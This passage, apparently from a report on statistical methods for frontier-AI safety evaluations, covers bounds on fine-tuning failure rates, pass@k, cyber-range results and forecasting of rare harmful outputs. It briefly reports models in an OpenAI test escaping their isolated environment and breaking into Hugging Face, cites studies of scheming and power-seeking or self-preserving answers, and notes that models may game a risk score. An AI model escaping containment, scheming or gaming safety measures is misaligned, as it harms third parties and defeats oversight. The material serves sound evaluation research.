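Changing the training settings also had a large effect. Starting from the same base model and training data, Mistral-7B failed in 21% of runs under one recipe and 2% under another, which adjusted more of the model's parameters and trained for longer at a lower learning rate. Qwen3-14B did not fail under either recipe.

This is a serious limitation for a developer that plans to publish a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can choose their own data and settings, and will probably keep adjusting them until the model does what they want. If a change of settings can cut a failure rate from 21% to 2%, another change could presumably raise the rate of dangerous runs by as much. The developer would need to test the recipes that a capable attacker would try, which is an elicitation problem. A tight bound on a weak recipe would give false reassurance about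 stronger ones.

### When the failure is a high score

A failure in these experiments is a low score, such as a detector that detects nothing. For a dangerous capability, the formula stays the same, but $k$ becomes the number of runs above the threshold. Pál and Makai propose this approach for reactor safety, where the danger is also an output that is too high. They count the simulations that stay below the technical limit and put a confidence interval around their share of the total, instead of estimating a high percentile.

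When there are several limits, as there are for frontier models, Pál and Makai count a run as safe only if it stays within every limit. Checking each limit separately is not enough, because if at most 5% of runs exceed the limit for biology and at most 5% exceed the one for cybersecurity, up to 10% may exceed at least one.

If 0.70 had been a danger threshold, a developer who looked only at the median would have wrongly cleared some of Choi and colleagues' recipes. RoBERTa-base, trained on 500 examples, had a median of 0.58, but 13 of its 59 runs reached 0.70. RoBERTa-large, adapted to dialogues, had a median of 0.50, no better than guessing, but one of its 29 runs reached 0.70. The 95% upper bounds on the share of runs that reach 0.70 are about 33% for the first recipe and about 15% for the second.

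If failure means a low score, a collapsed run counts as a failure, as it should, but if failure means a high score, the same run counts as safe even though it shows only that the training went wrong. Suppose that none of 59 runs exceeds the threshold but 12 of them collapsed. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is just under 5% for all runs and 6.2% for the 47 that trained properly. The larger figure is more relevant to an attacker, who would notice a broken model and train another, but both would be easy to report.

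A developer also can't infer how often runs turn out unexpectedly capable from how often they collapse. The experiments show that the method works on real training runs, but a developer would have to measure the rate of high scores separately.

### What counts as one trial

Developers more often have many attempts by one checkpoint than many training runs, and the same formulas can bound the success rate of those attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies them to tests of whether a model gives harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. That is good evidence against a rate of 1%, but a model with a true rate of 0.1% would still have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on the test.

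These figures assume 520 independent trials. If the prompts come in groups of ten similar ones, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect reduces them to the equivalent of about 270 independent trials. Kaur advises against putting that reduced number into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which applies only to whole numbers of independent trials. A tester should report the ordinary bound alongside one from a model that accounts for the grouping.

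The model card for Claude 2, one of Anthropic's early models, shows how easily an evaluation can omit the rate of harmful responses. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. This puts the share of such prompts between about 0.3% and 3.1%. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate the rate per response because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

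Trials are even harder to count in expert red teaming. If an expert tries a hundred attacks, each building on the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because they depend on each other. An independent second trial would mean starting again with another expert or a new seed. One trial can still be very informative if the method discriminates well between dangerous and safe models. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If it instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure cuts those odds by only a third. To know which case applies, testers need to try the method on a model that they know has the capability. Laboratories often have such a model but almost never report on it.

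*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses Clopper-Pearson to bound the rate of harmful outputs, and notes that the lower bound stays at zero until a harmful output appears. If harmful outputs are rare, seeing one may take an enormous sample. Until then, the tester can only say that the rate is below some limit and may be zero.

### The price of a bound

A recipe card with 59 runs takes 59 times as much training and testing as an ordinary model card. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, all 59 runs took under 7 minutes for BERT-base and about 2.6 hours for Qwen3-14B. Even 459 runs of the larger model would take only about 20 hours. They defend the extra computation on the grounds that the publisher does it once, whereas without a card every user has to discover the failures separately. Developers also use similar amounts of computation already. For example,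 BERT's creators recommended trying 18 combinations of settings to find a good one.

These replies are convincing for fine-tuning combined with automated tests. They don't help with the original training of a frontier model, which nobody will repeat 22 times, or with tests that involve people. Repeating Anthropic's 12-biologist virology trial for 59 checkpoints would take 708 participants.

Many good recipes also fail to pass. *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how to calculate the probability of passing before the test begins. A recipe passes if it has no more than a certain number of failures, so the answer is the binomial probability of that many or fewer at its true rate. With 59 runs and a 10% tolerance, a recipe can have at most two failures. Choi and colleagues give these probabilities of passing:

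| True failure rate | 22 runs | 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 98% |
| 3% | 51% | 74% |
| 5% | 32% | 43% |
| 10% | 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 1% | Under 1% |

So a recipe that fails in 5% of runs, half the permitted rate, passes only about four times in ten. Choi and colleagues reply that "not established" does not mean "bad", just as a drug label may state that the drug's safety in children has not been established without implying that it harms them. They also argue that any rule with the same chance of a wrong approval would need about as many runs to tell a 5% rate from a 10% rate. A developer that expects a rate near 5% can plan for 128 runs, which gives an 80% chance of passing.

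It is reasonable to reject some safe recipes to avoid a false all-clear for a weapons capability. The bound also gives developers a better incentive than the highest score does. The highest score tends to rise with every extra run, so a developer judged on it would benefit from testing as little as possible. Under the bound, planning more runs makes a safe recipe more likely to pass.

With only ten runs, though, the bound cannot separate good recipes from bad ones. Even if none of the ten runs produces the rare outcome, the upper bound on its rate is 26% at 95% confidence, so at a 10% tolerance every recipe fails whatever its scores. The developer learns that it needs more runs, which is useful, but it could have calculated that before training anything.

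### Near misses and the choice of threshold

Counting the runs that reach a threshold also discards how close the other runs came. If one recipe scores 0.59 on all ten runs and another scores 0.10 on all ten, neither reaches a threshold of 0.60, and both get a bound of 26%. Most people would worry more about the first recipe. Choi and colleagues publish every score on the card so that readers can see near misses, even though these don't affect the verdict.

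Those who prefer the mean and standard deviation can fairly object that the bound wastes data. If scores followed a normal distribution, the nine lower runs in the example would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of runs score below 0.60. The exact bound needs 59 clean runs to support the same claim. Using the mean and standard deviation is right if every run is a small variation on the same outcome, because similar scores are then evidence about unseen runs. But if training sometimes produces a quite different outcome, as it did for RoBERTa-large, nine similar scores show only that the other outcome is not very common.

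The choice of threshold can also determine the result. In the ten-run example, any threshold from 0.48 to just below 0.83 gives the same bound of 39%, but a threshold of 0.45 gives 61% and one of 0.90 gives 26%. Choi and colleagues found similar effects. DeBERTa-v3-base, trained on 500 examples, passed with two failures at a required score of 0.60 but did not pass at 0.70, where it had three. On the same data, RoBERTa-base had no failures at 0.50 and 24 at 0.55.

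They see this dependence as a reason to record the choice openly. They suggest publishing verdicts at several required scores, so that users who have chosen a score in advance can find the verdict that applies.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority, rather than developers, set an acceptable probability of failure before testing begins. They note that neither the EU's AI Act nor any other major framework gives a number. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Showing a rate that low from failure-free trials alone would take about three billion trials. Their method for checking the limit is less persuasive for small samples, because it transforms the scores to fit a normal distribution and then estimates the risk from its tail. Blatman and colleagues rejected that approach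 for their radiation data, arguing that a small sample cannot show whether the transformed tail is normal. An authority could set the limit but require an exact bound in place of this method.

Choi and colleagues set a 10% tolerance for faulty hallucination detectors. The same tolerance would be hard to defend for a recipe that might produce a model with expert knowledge of weapons, because someone who ran it ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one dangerous model.

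## Does a threshold refer to typical, best or repeated performance?

If a training recipe produces a dangerous model in one run out of ten, someone who uses it once has a 10% chance of getting such a model, and someone who uses it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one. People who prefer averages and people who prefer maxima or upper bounds often disagree about which figure a capability threshold refers to. The answer depends on who would use the model, how often they could try and whether they would recognise a success.

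### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

while the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed is $p^k$.

As the number of attempts grows, the chance of succeeding at least once and the chance of succeeding every time diverge quickly. A model that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but it will succeed in all ten only 35% of the time. If each attempt has a small probability $p$ of success, an attacker needs about $0.7/p$ attempts for an even chance of at least one success, which is seven attempts at a rate of 10% and 69 at a rate of 1%.

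The same formulas apply to training runs if $p$ is the exceedance rate. In the ten-run example, where one run scored above the threshold, the 95% lower and upper bounds on that rate were 0.5% and 39%. An attacker doing ten runs would therefore have anywhere from a 5% to a 99% chance of getting at least one dangerous model.

Estimating pass@$k$ from a sample also takes some care. With $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, putting $c/n$ into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The usual remedy is to calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain a success:

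$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With three successes in ten attempts, this method estimates pass@3 at 71%, compared with 66% from the simpler method. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate is 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise.

### Differences between tasks

An average success rate is not enough to calculate pass@$k$ when tasks differ in difficulty. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task per attempt, it will solve about 65% of them when given ten attempts at each. If it has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average is still 10%, but it will solve only about 45% with ten attempts at each, and more attempts can never raise this above 50%.

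Pass@$k$ rises steeply at first and then flattens out as the success rate $p$ increases, so an uneven spread of success rates always gives a lower pass@$k$ than an even one with the same average. Calculating pass@$k$ from the average success rate therefore overstates it, though in a dangerous-capability test overestimating is at least safer than underestimating.

When a threshold requires success on every attempt, the error is instead an underestimate. A model with a 50% chance of success on every task would succeed five times in a row on about 3% of tasks, while a model that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others would do so on 50%. An evaluator who had only the second model's average, and assumed it applied to every task, would greatly underestimate the model's reliability on the tasks it can do.

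Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports this kind of unevenness in tests with real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. A developer worried about the best-defended targets would learn little from the average of those figures.

### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, is a company network that requires 32 steps to take over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten, a result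 that the blog post *How good is Mythos?* describes as having "very wide uncertainty".

The exact 95% interval (the two-sided version of the Clopper-Pearson bound) for the success rate per attempt is 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview and 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5. These intervals are too wide to tell which model is better, or whether either succeeds more often than it fails.

They support some claims much better than others:

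| Claim about Mythos Preview | At the observed rate of 30% | Across the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds in one attempt | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| It succeeds at least once in ten attempts | 97% | 50% to nearly 100% |
| It succeeds three times in a row | 3% | 0.03% to 28% |

If the threshold concerns an attacker who can try ten times on such a network, there is already fairly strong evidence that the model has crossed it. But ten attempts are not enough to establish whether the model has crossed a threshold that requires it to break in reliably.

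Weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Theaper lists three completions of The Last Ones for GPT-5.5, up from two. Mythos Preview's rise from three completions of that range to six is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because two equally capable checkpoints that each succeed about half the time would differ by three or more completions in about 26% of ten-attempt comparisons. The Cooling Tower completions are stronger evidence, since the earlier checkpoint had got stuck on that range.

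A count of attempts also means little unless the budget for each attempt is known. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and models were still improving near that limit, so one longer attempt can replace several shorter ones. *How good is Mythos?* reports that GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token than Mythos Preview. If both models use about the same number of tokens, one attempt by Mythos Preview costs at least as much as four by GPT-5.5. At the original observed rates, Mythos Preview was slightly ahead per attempt, but four attempts by GPT-5.5 would have a 59% chance of at least one success, against 30% for a single attempt by Mythos Preview.

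For the newest models, the choice of measure no longer matters on these ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 74% to 100%, so its typical and best performance are both far above any plausible threshold. Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's unfinished attempts could make that model look more reliable than it is, but doesn't affect the finding that it can break in.

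### Who gets to try again

The case for pass@$k$ is strongest when attempts are cheap, the attacker can recognise a success and failures have no consequences. Breaking into a copy of software on one's own computer meets all three conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt on Zero Energy cost $168, so ten attempts at that price would cost $1,680.

Attacking someone else's network is different, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Suppose that each failure has a probability $d$ of getting the attacker locked out for good. An attacker who continues until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

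$$\frac{p}{p+d(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 30%, this is 100% if defenders notice no failures, 81% if they notice one in ten, 46% if they notice half, and 30% if they notice every one. When detection is good, the relevant measure is therefore closer to success on a single attempt than to the best of many. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. A measure that assumes unlimited attempts may overstate the danger to such systems.

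Recognising a success matters most in biology. If a model gives a novice ten laboratory protocols and only one works, the ten are no more useful than a single protocol unless the novice can tell which one works. If they pick at random, their chance of success is the model's average. An expert could discard most of the bad protocols, so something close to pass@10 is a better measure for them. The same results can therefore put a model below a threshold for novices and above one for experts.

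This is a good reason to specify the attacker before choosing a statistic. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends that evaluators name the harmful outcome, the actor, the resources the actor already has and the obstacle that the model removes, then measure the change in speed, scale, reliability and concealment. One of its examples shows why the outcome matters. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing several stages of the practical work, which requires a series of successes rather than the single success of writing a good protocol.

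A threshold for automating AI research seems to call for typical performance for the same reason. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 20-step project only about 1% of the time, so its best run is a poor guide to whether it can replace a research team.

However, this depends on whether anyone notices the errors. If the model or a test program can check each step and try again, the probability of completing $m$ steps with up to $r$ tries at each is

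$$\big(1-(1-p)^r\big)^m.$$

With two tries at each step, the 20-step project succeeds 44% of the time, and with three it succeeds 85% of the time. Retries should help with much of AI research, because it produces numbers that a computer can check, such as how fast a program runs. They would help much less with choosing a research question, where a mistake may take months to show. Retries don't help at all if the model can't do one of the steps, since the project's chance of success is then zero, however high the average success rate across steps.

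Typical performance is the right measure only for AI research that nobody can easily check. A company with a reliable test and plenty of computing power can turn occasional successes into steady progress.

Some harms involve no attacker at all. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to attack that company. In cases like this, the number of tries is simply the number of times that people use the model. The plain average is then the right summary, and differences between tasks do no harm as long as the test contains the same mix of tasks as real use. (Tests rarely contain enough uses to measure such a rate directly, so developers have to forecast it.)

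### How safety policies word their thresholds

The developers' own policies do not settle on one measure. The thresholds of OpenAI and Google point to different quantities:

| Threshold | Wording | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology | The model's help "enables" novices to create known threats | Unclear: one success or reliable help |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Number of targets solved at least once |
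| OpenAI, Critical, self-improvement | AI progress five times as fast, "sustainably for several months" | Typical performance over time |
| Google, cybersecurity | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Average rate times damage |
| Google, automating AI research | Can do the work of any relevant research team at similar cost | Reliable performance within a budget |
| Google, stealth and situational awareness | Google "cannot rule out" that the model undermines human control | Upper bound |

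Most of the ambiguity comes from the word "can" and similar words. In ordinary English, we say that a person who has once run a mile in four minutes can run a four-minute mile, but we wouldn't say that a surgeon who succeeds in one operation out of ten can perform that operation. OpenAI's definitions don't specify which sense applies. Its rule for testing favours the first, since OpenAI wants evaluations to approximate everything an attacker could extract from the model.

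The cybersecurity definition is ambiguous in another way. Under OpenAI's second route to Critical, a model must devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, but it need not do so against "many" systems. A model with a single success might therefore qualify by the second route but not the first. AISI supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical, and 23 successes in 23 completed attempts leave little room for dispute. A model that had solved Zero Energy once in 12 attempts would have been much harder to classify.

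Google's phrase "expected harm" refers to an average of possible harms, each weighted by its probability. A 1% chance of a catastrophe therefore counts, but only a tenth as much as a 10% chance. This rules out the median and the trimmed mean, which can ignore a 1% chance completely, and the maximum, which would be the same whether the chance was 1% or 10%. To apply the definition, Google would have to estimate how many people would try to cause harm and how much damage they would do, neither of which a test score measures.

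The cost condition in Google's threshold for automating AI research limits how many retries count. A model that needs a thousand attempts to match one researcher's work does not meet the threshold if those attempts cost more than the researcher.

### Early-warning levels and safety buffers

Google sets its alert thresholds below its critical levels and calls the gap a safety buffer. The buffer's main purpose is to allow for progress between full assessments, and Google may test more often or move the alert if models improve faster than it expected. The buffer therefore doesn't replace a statistical margin, and evaluators still need to calculate an upper bound.

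A buffer meant to cover progress between tests must be larger if it also has to cover other sources of uncertainty. Suppose that the critical level on a test is 0.60, the alert is at 0.50 and a model scores 0.48 with a standard error of 0.04. The score does not trigger the alert, but the model's true average could easily be 0.56. That would leave only 0.04 of the buffer for improvements before the next test, differences between training runs and better elicitation by attackers. Google acknowledges that others may put far more effort into elicitation than it does and says its assessments therefore have to be conservative. It does not publish how much of the buffer is for each purpose.

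A buffer can work as a statistical margin if all runs are small variations on the same outcome. If a recipe's true mean is at the alert level of 0.50 and its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04, only about 0.6% of runs will exceed 0.60. A developer with good evidence for that distribution could reasonably rely on the alert.

In the ten-run example, the mean is 0.47 and the interquartile mean is 0.435, so neither would trigger an alert at 0.50, although one run scored 0.83. Applying the alert to the highest score would catch that run, but only because it happened to be among the ten the developer saw. The highest of the other nine scores was 0.48, too low to trigger the alert. An alert set below the threshold on the same scale therefore provides almost no protection when a recipe occasionally produces a quite different kind of model.

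The size of the buffer also depends on a forecast of progress, and those forecasts have been unstable. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks at which models succeed 80% of the time. Over six months, the first estimate implies growth by a factor of 1.7 and the second by a factor of 2.4, so a buffer based on the first would have been too small. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

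On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from no successes to success in every completed attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". An alert set at a 20% success rate would have given no advance warning, because no tested model scored between zero and the top score.

Partial credit gives earlier warning than full completion. Before any model completed The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, but its best attempt reached 28. The next notable model from the same company finished the range, so the best attempt was a better indicator than the average of what was coming. This is one case, picked with hindsight, but it makes sense to set an early alert on the best partial result even if the threshold itself concerns typical performance.

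Early alerts have one advantage over a confidence bound, which is that a developer can set them very low and tolerate many false alarms. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google first looks more closely, with outside experts if needed, which is much less disruptive than cancelling a release. But Google may also respond by moving the alert, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That may be right when the test turns out to be too easy, but it resembles changing a statistical rule after seeing the data. Readers could judge the change better if Google published the old alert, the new one and the reason.

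Developers also need to limit how long they rely on a result below an alert threshold. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They note that if a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular test are below the critical level too. They object that the company is trying to improve some of the underlying abilities in the meantime, and want it to state what evidence would end the assumption. AISI's estimate of Mythos Preview's abilities changed with a newer checkpoint, without a new model being announced, which suggests that their concern is justified.

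### Wording that would settle the question

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google had used its argument when deciding to release the model or had published it only as research. They also found no definition of "severe harm", so they chose their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. OpenAI's policy defines the term as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two evaluators who agree on every score could therefore reach opposite verdicts if they define severe harm differently.

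A threshold would answer this question if it stated who is acting, what counts as success, how many attempts they get and at what cost, the highest acceptable probability of success, and how confident the developer must be. For a cyberattack, it could read: "A model is below this level if we are 95% confident that an attacker with ten attempts, each costing up to $200, has at most a 5% chance of breaking into a specified kind of target."

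The wording would then determine the calculation, so nobody would need to argue about averages and maxima in general. Each trial is a batch of ten attempts on one target, and it succeeds if any attempt works. By the formula for a clean record, 59 batches without a success are enough. If the evaluators draw a new target at random for each batch, they don't have to assume that all targets are equally hard. The test would take 590 attempts and cost at most $118,000, which is small for a company that trains frontier models.

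A threshold for automating AI research would be worded quite differently. It might require a model to complete at least half of a random sample of month-long projects, without human rescue and at no greater cost than a research team. Evaluators could test this with an average success rate and an uncertainty interval, but not with a single brilliant project, which would not show how often the model succeeds.

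For a model whose weights will be public, the trials have to be training runs. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that someone with ten runs has at most a 5% chance of getting a dangerous model. The exceedance rate must then be no more than about 0.5% per run, and showing this takes 585 runs of each recipe, none of which exceeds the threshold. At the speed Choi and colleagues reported for their 15-billion-parameter model, the runs would take about 26 hours per recipe.

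OpenAI is rewriting its policy, most of which dates back to 2023 according to Axios, and could adopt wording of this kind. Even with more precise wording, the company or a regulator would have to decide whether 5% is an acceptable risk and whether to assume an attacker has ten attempts or a thousand. They would have to make those judgements openly, before testing begins.

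## Can rare outcomes be forecast from a small sample?

Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model help with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from the public would contain about a hundred. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses this example to explain why a developer might need to forecast failures it has never seen. Some researchers think ordinary results contain enough information about rare failures to make such a forecast. Others hold that a developer can vouch only for failure rates it has run enough trials to check.

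### From elicitation probabilities to a forecast

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents the best-known forecasting method. It starts from the fact that a model that refuses a prompt once may still comply if someone sends the same prompt thousands of times. A prompt's elicitation probability is the share of its responses that show the harmful behaviour. ("Elicitation" here concerns a single fixed prompt, not the effort testers put into bringing out a model's abilities.) If a model refuses a thousand prompts once each, the results look the same, but the prompts' elicitation probabilities show which ones came closest to causing a failure.

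Testing one response per request can miss harmful answers that appear in repeated sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely words, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each.

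To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues draw a set of prompts from the same source as the prompts the model will meet in use, and measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each. These probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, so they convert each one to a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ and has no upper limit. They then take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores stands for roughly the top one in 1,000 prompts, the next highest for the top two in 1,000, and so on. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of all prompts that score above $\psi$, they fit the straight line

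$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

to those ten points and extend it. Among $n$ prompts, the highest score should be near the one that a single prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S=1/n$ gives the forecast:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

The line means that $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$, so $-\ln p$ has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, as the forecast assumes, the worst of 10,000 prompts should succeed about 0.2% of the time, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%.

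The justification comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution, whatever the original distribution. One of these, the Gumbel family, gives the straight line. The theory doesn't determine which family applies to a particular model. Jones and colleagues chose Gumbel partly by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how language models improve regularly as training grows, and the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts worked.

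They also use the fitted tail to forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one of $n$ responses will be harmful. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to elicit a harmful response. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting one, at least one will do so about 63% of the time.

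### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. They had a Claude model without refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each, then measured how likely four other models were to respond with a particular sentence of harmful information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with what happened over much larger numbers. As a rival method, they assumed that all the scores followed a normal distribution and extrapolated from the mean and standard deviation. The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

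| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means a forecast is off by a factor of about 50, which is poor by most standards, though the probabilities were often very small. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the rival method, which extrapolates from the mean and standard deviation. The rival method was therefore more likely to give false reassurance, and it was also less accurate. Increasing the sample from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the line's average error from about 2.0 to 1.3 but barely improved the rival method.

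The probability of one exact sentence is quick to compute but misses every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 or 500 responses to each prompt and looked for a key word that useful instructions would contain. The average error was only 0.17, but the probabilities were much larger, which left less room for error. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

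They also tested whether system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The line was again more accurate than the rival method on single questions, but the two were about equally accurate on averages and other summaries over ten questions.

The forecasts in these experiments reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, because checking them meant generating the larger set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they have not shown this. Unlike most dangerous-capability tests, their misuse experiments measure how reliably a model withholds facts that it has been trained not to give. It is not known whether the odds of breaking into a well-defended network follow a similar line. A tester could try the method with partial-credit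 scores, but could not fit a line if the model scored zero on every target.

### Where the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. The failure they forecast was a response that begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, the forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of more than 60.

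They trace such errors to the assumptions that the tail stays straight out to the rarity being forecast and that the sample includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one kind is too rare to appear in the sample but common enough to appear in use, the line describes only the other prompts. A better way of drawing the line would not fix this, because the sample may contain no information about the missing kind.

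Chance alone also causes large errors. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate how far the forecast would miss if the tail were straight and the tester used the ten highest of 44 scores to predict the highest of 891. One unit of error is a factor of 2.7 in the rarity of a prompt that reaches the forecast score. The typical error is 3.2 units, which is more than the 3.0 units covered by the whole extrapolation from 44 prompts to 891. On average this noise raises the forecast, which is the safer direction, but the forecast will be lower if the sample is missing a kind of prompt, and too low if the tail is heavier than the line assumes.

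They propose fine-tuning the model until its tail is easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. A version that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. The largest model they trained had eight billion parameters. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower its score without becoming safer. Public weights add another difficulty, because an attacker can train the model again.

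Angell and colleagues avoid extrapolating within a prompt by producing the rare responses on purpose. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample from that, and correct for the alteration. If $q(x)$ is the probability that the unsafe version gives response $x$, $p(x)$ is the original model's probability and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ responses is

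$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

A harmful response that the unsafe version gives a thousand times as often therefore counts as a thousandth of a response. This technique, importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses. It requires access to the weights, which a developer has, and they tested it only on small models answering single questions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests feeding such direct estimates into the forecast by Jones and colleagues, which would at least make the points on the line more accurate. Training runs have no obvious equivalent, because nobody knows in advance which seeds would produce a dangerous checkpoint.

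### The price of counting instead

Counting how often an outcome occurs requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it takes many trials. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials in which the outcome never occurs, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. The median cost of a successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range was $168. At that price, 3,000 trials would cost about $500,000 and three million would cost about $500 million. Fine-tuning runs cost less, but at the speed Choi and colleagues reported for their 15-billion-parameter model, 3,000 runs would take five and a half days and three million would take 15 years.

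Aviation engineers had met this problem by the early 1990s, when aircraft began to depend on software that was supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a tester would wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

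Butler and Finelli also considered whether extrapolation could help. A program's failure rate tends to fall along a fairly regular curve as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, it fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Extending that curve, they found that the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but that the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. Even a correct forecast could therefore save hardly any testing.

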